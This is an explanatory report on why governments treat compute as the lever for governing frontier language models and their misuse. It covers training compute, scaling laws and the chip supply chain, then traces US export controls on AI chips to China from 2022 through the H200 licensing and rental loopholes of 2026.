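# Computing power and malicious use: why governments worry about frontier language models, and what they have done or proposed

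## Why computing power and misuse became government concerns

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can then write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Governments have two main worries about the most capable ones, called frontier models. The first is that a rival state might gain economic or military power by building them, which takes very large amounts of computing power. The second is that criminals, terrorists or hostile states might use them to do harm, such as breaking into hospital computers, making a biological weapon or spreading propaganda before an election.

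Worries about rivals lead to policies such as limits on chip sales, and worries about criminal misuse lead to policies such as safety tests. Computing power matters to both because the amount that goes into a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be, and so to how much a rival could gain from it and how much damage a criminal could do with it.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The computer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During pre-training, the longest stage of training, the developer's computers run a passage through the model, measure how far its prediction was from the actual next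 token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In the shorter stages that follow, developers tune the model on chosen examples, human ratings of its output, or problems with checkable answers.

Running a finished model, with its weights fixed, is called inference. A big training run uses many thousands of chips, while a single copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen, by an estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But a popular model has hundreds of millions of users, and serving them all takes far more chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 compute (computing power, or the chips that supply it) for inference and the other half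 for research and training. So a government that limits a rival's chips limits how many copies of a model the rival can run, as well as how large a model it can train.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that can do 312 trillion operations a second. An A100 running at that speed for a week would do 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

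For most language models a short rule gives the total for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting. To make a prediction the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations per weight per token. Working back through the model to find how each weight should change takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

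6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That would take about 200,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week, and in practice chips never sustain full speed. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models the rule counts only the weights in use.

### How large the largest runs are

Llama 3.1 405B is now well behind the frontier. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times the Llama figure, and cost $490 million, based on 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time at a rental price of about two dollars an hour. Both estimates are based on public statements from xAI that were often vague, and Epoch AI labels the compute figure "speculative" in its table of models.

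The same table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, two 2026 models that score far above Grok 4 on Epoch's index of capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in seventeen months. Somebody has very probably done a larger training run than Grok 4's since, without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate its size.

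Training costs have risen more slowly than compute, by 3.5 times a year, because each dollar buys more arithmetic as chips improve. The rest of the growth in compute comes from using more chips at once and training for longer. Training runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4 times a year, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027.

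Staying at the frontier costs far more than a single training run, though. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments, not for the final runs that produced its models. GPT-5 was unusual in that its final run took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet by Epoch AI's figures OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A state that wants its own frontier developer needs money on that scale and must also obtain the chips.

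### Scaling laws

Companies spend like this because of a pattern that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes and plotted their loss, a measure of how wrong the next-token predictions are, against compute, parameters and data. The points fell along smooth curves. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11 per cent, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, but scaling up still reduced loss. Developers could now forecast roughly how much a bigger budget would lower the loss. Such forecasts are rare in research, and they gave developers a good argument to put to investors.

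An 11 per cent cut in loss mattered because practical abilities improved with it, though less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until the score jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring, because a test that gives no credit for near misses will show a sudden leap even if the underlying skill improved steadily. That is probably right about some of the jumps, but it should reassure officials less than it might seem to, because a break-in or a bomb also either works or fails.

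### The companies that make the chips

Almost all of this compute comes from specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the supply chain, starting with design. Nvidia, in California, is the largest designer. It accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five biggest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the others. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer to produce and is delivered as a set of files, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank IAPS.

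Nvidia sends those files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, an island that China claims as its own. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest patterns, which have features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

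A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so TSMC packages each one with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips. In late 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could produce.

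The finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A typical data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion before it opens.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues concluded that chips are the input a government could realistically control, because compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. They used their own judgement to grade each input, and the trained model, on all four properties.

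| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because large clusters of chips need large buildings and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the largest data centres of 2026 approach a gigawatt, about the demand of a million American homes. Satellites can find most of them. An owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing, which satellite images don't show. Either the owner has to report it or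 someone has to monitor the work, and both raise questions of privacy and trade secrets. Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites, which would make it harder to detect.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same moment, but a published algorithm or a downloaded model costs almost nothing to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Excludability seems the strongest of the four claims, but it concerns only physical possession. A buyer barred by law from getting a chip can still rent time on one in another country or pay a smuggler.

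Compute is easier to quantify than talent because anyone can count chips and look up their speed, but officials run into problems when they use it as a proxy for danger. No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and later tuning can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, usually for about 1 per cent of the pre-training cost, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* also cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Epoch AI's table of models includes a more extreme example. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores about the same as Grok 4 on the capabilities index with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than one-eightieth of Grok 4's figure. The Grok estimate is uncertain and the index is only one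 measure, so the true gap may be much smaller. Even so, a fixed number of FLOP clearly does not correspond to the same level of ability for long.

The shares above show the concentration, and new entrants would need years to change them. Concentration is also the property that policy itself can reduce, because a country that loses access to a supplier has a strong reason to build its own. Huawei already makes its chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

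Sastry and colleagues concede most of these limits. They also warn that a body that decides who may have compute holds a great deal of power, and for that reason they would leave small-scale computing unregulated. The remaining argument for controlling compute is that, although controls on it are imperfect, the alternatives are even harder to control.

### An asset and a hazard

Governments want frontier models but also want to guard against them. They have paid for chip factories and subsidised computing for researchers. Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Governments do this because better models may give a country faster science, a more productive economy and better intelligence and weapons. American companies start far ahead in computing power. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, all American or American-owned, were using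 the equivalent of about six million H100 chips at the end of 2025.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 described models that might pose a serious risk to security by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations". President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in 2025, but policy debates still use both examples.

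Officials see frontier models as both an asset and a hazard because the useful skill and the dangerous skill are often the same. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank's engineers repair it or help a thief get in. This makes it hard to agree on timing, since people who focus on the hazard want a few more months of testing, which delays the model for those who want the asset sooner. Both groups want to prevent theft. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the country loses its lead, and the thief can remove the safeguards from the copy.

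### Misuse, uplift and marginal risk

Misuse is harm that a person or state causes on purpose with a model's help. It does not include accidents or harm that arises from a model's own aims. The latter is the subject of a separate field of research.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. It is a better test of misuse risk than whether the model can produce dangerous information, because libraries and search engines contain dangerous information too. A model that reproduces a textbook page on toxins gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, but one that identifies why a novice's last three attempts failed might give a lot.

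Marginal risk, like uplift, is measured against what existing tools already allow, but it covers society as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to make a poison and two would succeed with a search engine. If a model raises this to six, the uplift is threefold and the marginal risk is four extra poisonings a year. Marginal risk can also change while uplift stays the same. It rises if the model tempts another thousand people to try, and falls if the model helps hospitals treat the victims.

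Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the tools already available, which include last year's models, so a developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk at every release while the total risk grows. Defenders of the measure reasonably reply that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. But that argument addresses only the effect of a single release, and governments also have to consider how risk builds up over successive releases.

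### Where governments can act

A government can step in at the chips, at the training run, or at access to the finished model.

Restricting chips lets governments act earliest, before a model exists, and it works even against a developer who refuses to cooperate. It is also the least precise option, because the same chip might help an army or a drug company. Withholding chips does nothing about models that already exist.

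Rules on large training runs affect few organisations because few can afford them, and developers can estimate the compute before they start. Laws in several places now impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They argue that tests of a model's capabilities should decide what happens next. The thresholds miss small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous in biology or war.

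Controls on access act closest to the harm, so they can be the most precise. A developer can check who its customers are, train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious use, or release the model to a few trusted organisations first. Most industries are regulated roughly this way, with laws that restrict harmful products and uses but leave research alone. Critics of earlier intervention want the same approach for AI. They warn that licences for large training runs would protect the biggest companies from competition and encourage them to capture their regulator.

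Sastry and colleagues answer that controlling access to a model comes too late for the most serious risks. A single copy runs on so few chips that nobody could find every copy in use, and thieves can steal weights. One successful use may also be enough, because a design for a new pathogen can spread without the model that produced it. Their case is weaker for everyday fraud, where the harm comes from many small uses and ordinary policing can catch up. It is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once the weights are public, the developer can't check who uses the model or shut it off, so a government that wants to influence how it is used has to act before release.

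## The US limits on chip sales to China, 2022 to January 2026

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in the autumn of 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps a list of sensitive goods. Exporters need a licence from BIS before they can send listed goods to certain countries. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless the applicant gives an exceptional reason, so the licence requirement amounts to a ban. It reviews others case by case and may well approve them.

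### The October 2022 rule and the chips built to fit it

The first restriction came in late August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and new H100 chips to China and Russia, because military users might obtain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule on 7 October. Officials said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military planning, build autonomous military systems and monitor its citizens. They applied the rule to every buyer in China, including ordinary internet companies, because the Chinese government encourages civilian firms to share technology with the armed forces and an American exporter can't see where a chip goes after delivery.

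Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a wider aim than keeping chips away from the Chinese army. He said in a speech that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that for advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chinese officials accused Washington of trying to hold back their economy.

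Under the October rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. The first was 4,800 for the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The A100 scored 4,992 on the first and exactly 600 on the second, so BIS evidently set both limits with that chip in mind.

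BIS limited interconnect speed because developers train frontier models on thousands of chips, which each do part of the work and must combine their results at every step. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow links should therefore be fine for ordinary computing but poor for large training runs.

Nvidia designed around this within a few weeks. BIS had published two limits and restricted only chips that reached both, so Nvidia had to stay under just one, and it chose the one that hurt customers less. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and its arithmetic speed unchanged. The H800, an H100 with the same cut, followed in 2023. Both were legal to sell in China without a licence. The slower links slow large training runs somewhat, but programmers can hide part of the delay by having the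 chips calculate while data is in transit.

### Reaching chips made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and they can reach China without entering the United States. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The version BIS wrote for AI chips in 2022 also required that the item exceed the performance limits and that the seller know, or have reason to know, that it was going to China.

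Nearly every advanced chip meets the technology condition. Designers lay out circuits with software from Synopsys and Cadence, and factories everywhere use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all of which are American companies. If a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a licence from BIS because it makes the chip on American machines, even though no American firm is involved in the sale. The United States used an earlier form of the rule against Huawei in 2020, and Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer.

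The weak point of the limits is that they rely on a chip factory knowing who its real customer is. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

### The October 2023 rule

A year after the first rule, BIS closed the gap that the A800 and H800 had gone through. It dropped the interconnect limit and kept the arithmetic one, now under the name of total processing performance (TPP):

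TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Multiplying by bit length lets BIS compare chips fairly, because most AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is the same either way:

A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were. The A100's TPP was slightly above this limit, and the H100's was more than three times the limit. The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the A100 and H100 respectively, so they now needed a licence too.

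If BIS had limited only TPP, a manufacturer could also have avoided the rule by splitting a large chip into four small ones, each below 4,800, for the customer to join up again. So BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has a density of about 19. A quarter of an H100 would have the same density, although its TPP would be only about 4,000. Chips with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence if their TPP was at least 1,600. For a band of chips below these limits, the exporter had to notify the government and wait to see whether it objected.

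Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside the band as well. The band started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of fairly low density, and at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP above 1,600. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.

The table gives the figures for the main Nvidia chips in this story, from the company's specifications and rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position on direct sales to China |
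|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Restricted from October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Halted April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
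| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H20's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is higher than the H100's. This matters a great deal for inference, the work of answering users, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and it often spends more time fetching than calculating. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed and would be a poor choice for a big training run, but it can match the H100 at some inference work. BIS had written a rule about training at a time when inference was becoming a larger share of the demand for chips. In December 2024 it restricted separate sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but sales of memory already packaged inside an H20 stayed legal.

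### The AI Diffusion Rule

By then officials were also worried about chips reaching China through other countries. In 2023 BIS had extended the licence requirement to more than 40 additional countries. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it issued a worldwide system called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. For China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS kept its presumption that export licences would be denied. The other 120 or so countries would each get a quota. The basic national allowance was a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at roughly 15,800 TPP each. A country or company that accepted American security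 standards could get more, and small orders did not count towards the quota.

American cloud companies could obtain a general permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one of the middle countries. These limits reflected the Biden administration's aim of spreading American chips around the world while keeping the largest training clusters at home or with close allies. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

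Companies and governments objected at once. Nvidia called the rule an overreach that would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. The rule put Poland, a NATO member, in the middle group with India, Israel and Switzerland. Germany was in the top group, so the rule split the European Union's single market. The complaint about allies seems fair, and BIS could have met it by moving some countries into the top group. It is harder to say whether Washington needs quotas to stop chips leaking to China, or whether checking individual buyers would be enough.

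On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the rule wasn't "worth replacing" and would have stymied the global AI ecosystem, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

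### The H20, banned and then allowed

The new administration was at first stricter than the old one on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect, now needed a licence. It cited the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

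Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could ship the H20 again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In August the company agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application.

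Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television in July that the aim of the reversal was to sell China enough chips that its developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack". Within weeks, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were very small for a company of its size, at about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

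### The January 2026 rule on the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications for chips under certain limits case by case instead of presuming denial.

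To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is comfortably under both limits. AMD's rival MI325X is only just under, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, and Nvidia's newer B200 is far over. BIS had by now learned to limit memory bandwidth as well as processing power. It also required that a chip already be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800, and sell it to China under this policy.

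The volume cap limits the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the total TPP of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The count runs from the chip's first American sale to the date of the application. In a hypothetical case, a company that had shipped one million units of a chip in the United States could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Because the American total is cumulative, past sales still count towards the cap even after most American buyers have moved on from the chip.

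The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any order from an American customer, and that they won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for the United States. This only partly answers the complaint that every chip sold to China is one fewer for an American developer, because memory has limited production at least as much as factory space has. If Nvidia bought up scarce memory for H200s and this delayed orders from AMD's American customers, Nvidia could still truthfully certify that its own orders were on time.

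Before export, a laboratory located and headquartered in the United States must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. It measures TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect and memory capacity, and confirms that none exceeds what the licence allows. These tests would catch a mislabelled chip, but they cannot show who will use it once it reaches a data centre in China.

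BIS relies on checks by the buyer for that. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must describe how the Chinese customer screens its own clients and secures the building. If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The customer may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone outside the application unless BIS agrees. On paper, these conditions cover many of the ways a chip could end up serving the Chinese military. But nearly all the information comes from the Chinese buyer, through an American seller who wants the sale to go through. BIS reserved the right to confirm it by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it has few methods available inside China.

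The government also takes a share of the money through a tariff that is legally separate from the licence. A law-firm commentary on JD Supra described Trump's December announcement as allowing sales in return for a 25 per cent fee. The administration then collected the fee as an import duty, under a law that permits tariffs on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the duty used the same chip performance thresholds as the export rule.

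TSMC makes the H200s in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips therefore have to go to the United States, where Nvidia pays the import duty and the laboratory tests them, before they go on to China. Charging the duty on imports also lets the government avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

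### Would selling keep China dependent?

Kessler said in the press release announcing the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia had for years made a fuller version of this argument, based on software. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. According to this argument, Chinese developers will keep writing for CUDA if they can buy Nvidia chips, and their money will pay for Nvidia's next design. Otherwise they will learn to use Huawei's chips, giving Huawei the revenue and experience it needs to improve and eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries too.

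Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Trump gave more domestic reasons, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quoted him on American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

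Critics answer that the Chinese government was funding a domestic chip industry well before 2022 and will keep doing so even if Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia. They also say that Huawei has plenty of customers but too little manufacturing capacity. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, an H200 sold to Alibaba takes no business from Huawei and adds to China's computing power. Some of that power will go to companies that compete with American developers, and some may reach the Chinese armed forces. A chip also keeps working for years after the US government ends sales, which limits the leverage the sale can give.

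The effect of selling H200s to China therefore depends largely on whether Huawei is held back by demand or by production. Prices suggest that Chinese buyers are short of good chips from any source. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities. On that evidence, the critics are probably right about the next year or two, when most H200s would add to Chinese production rather than replace it. The dependence argument gets stronger later, once Chinese factories can make enough chips for buyers to have a real choice, but only if the Chinese government lets companies choose.

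The critics also distrusted how officials were running the policy. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in wider talks with China. He said BIS had not added a Chinese company to its main list of restricted firms since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. In November *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales quickly. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026), three people described the pressure, and two of them said that in some cases Kessler wanted approval over the objections of other departments.

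### What Washington approved and what China received

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the same committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish the licence records, which BIS had given Congress in confidence. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records ran to 11 May. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that BIS had by then approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries were approved for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

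If all of those chips arrived, they would give Chinese companies about a seventh as much computing power as the five big American developers were using at the end of 2025, which is a large addition but not enough to close the gap.

The Defense Department lists all four buyers as companies with ties to the Chinese military. The listing alone does not block a licence, so BIS could approve sales to them under a rule that excludes military users. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. BIS replied that it had always been open with Congress about its approvals and refusals. Nvidia said its shipments were limited and legal.

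Far fewer chips reached the mainland, mainly because the Chinese government held them back. By January, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). China's main planning agency had to approve every purchase, and for months it approved none. In mid-July, Kessler told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

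The first sizeable deliveries came soon afterwards. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to a *Financial Times* report that Tom's Hardware covered in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (2026). That is a small share of either company's allowance, but 10,000 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed for three months would do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is close to what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and several times the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

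Beijing wanted most of the remaining chips kept off the mainland, and regulators pointed buyers to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting there by early November. *The Information* had reported in July that Chinese officials might let companies import fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted firms to favour Chinese processors for inference. This looks deliberate. Chinese officials seem to believe the American argument about dependence, so they let in enough H200s to help their best developers with the hardest work while reserving the larger, steadier market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 per cent to zero.

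Nvidia's accounts suggest that it sold little to China. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, it amounts to about 80,000 chips, and Nvidia had probably not yet recorded sales of most of the stock in Hong Kong.

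Meanwhile, Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export limits. The orders total more than $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia fills them, the cards will bring in many times as much revenue as the H200 did.

Kress also said on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that no further restrictions on Nvidia's older chips were needed.

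## Chips rented or smuggled outside China, and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them, either by buying them for a subsidiary in another country or by renting time on chips that somebody else owns. It can also get chips into China through smugglers. Until November 2026, American law required a licence for buying through a subsidiary, made smuggling a crime, and allowed renting.

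### Renting and buying abroad

Renting was legal because BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network did not fall under its export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. When chips are rented this way, they stay where they are and only data crosses the border. So a Malaysian company could buy several thousand H100s without a licence and rent them all to a Chinese developer that could not lawfully buy them.

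*The Wall Street Journal* described one such arrangement in June 2025. Four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there containing Nvidia chips, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The engineers planned to take the finished model's weights home.

Since 17 November 2023, BIS had required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company was based elsewhere. This should have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, such as a cloud company ordering them through an office in Singapore.

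The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the licence requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. It also said that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

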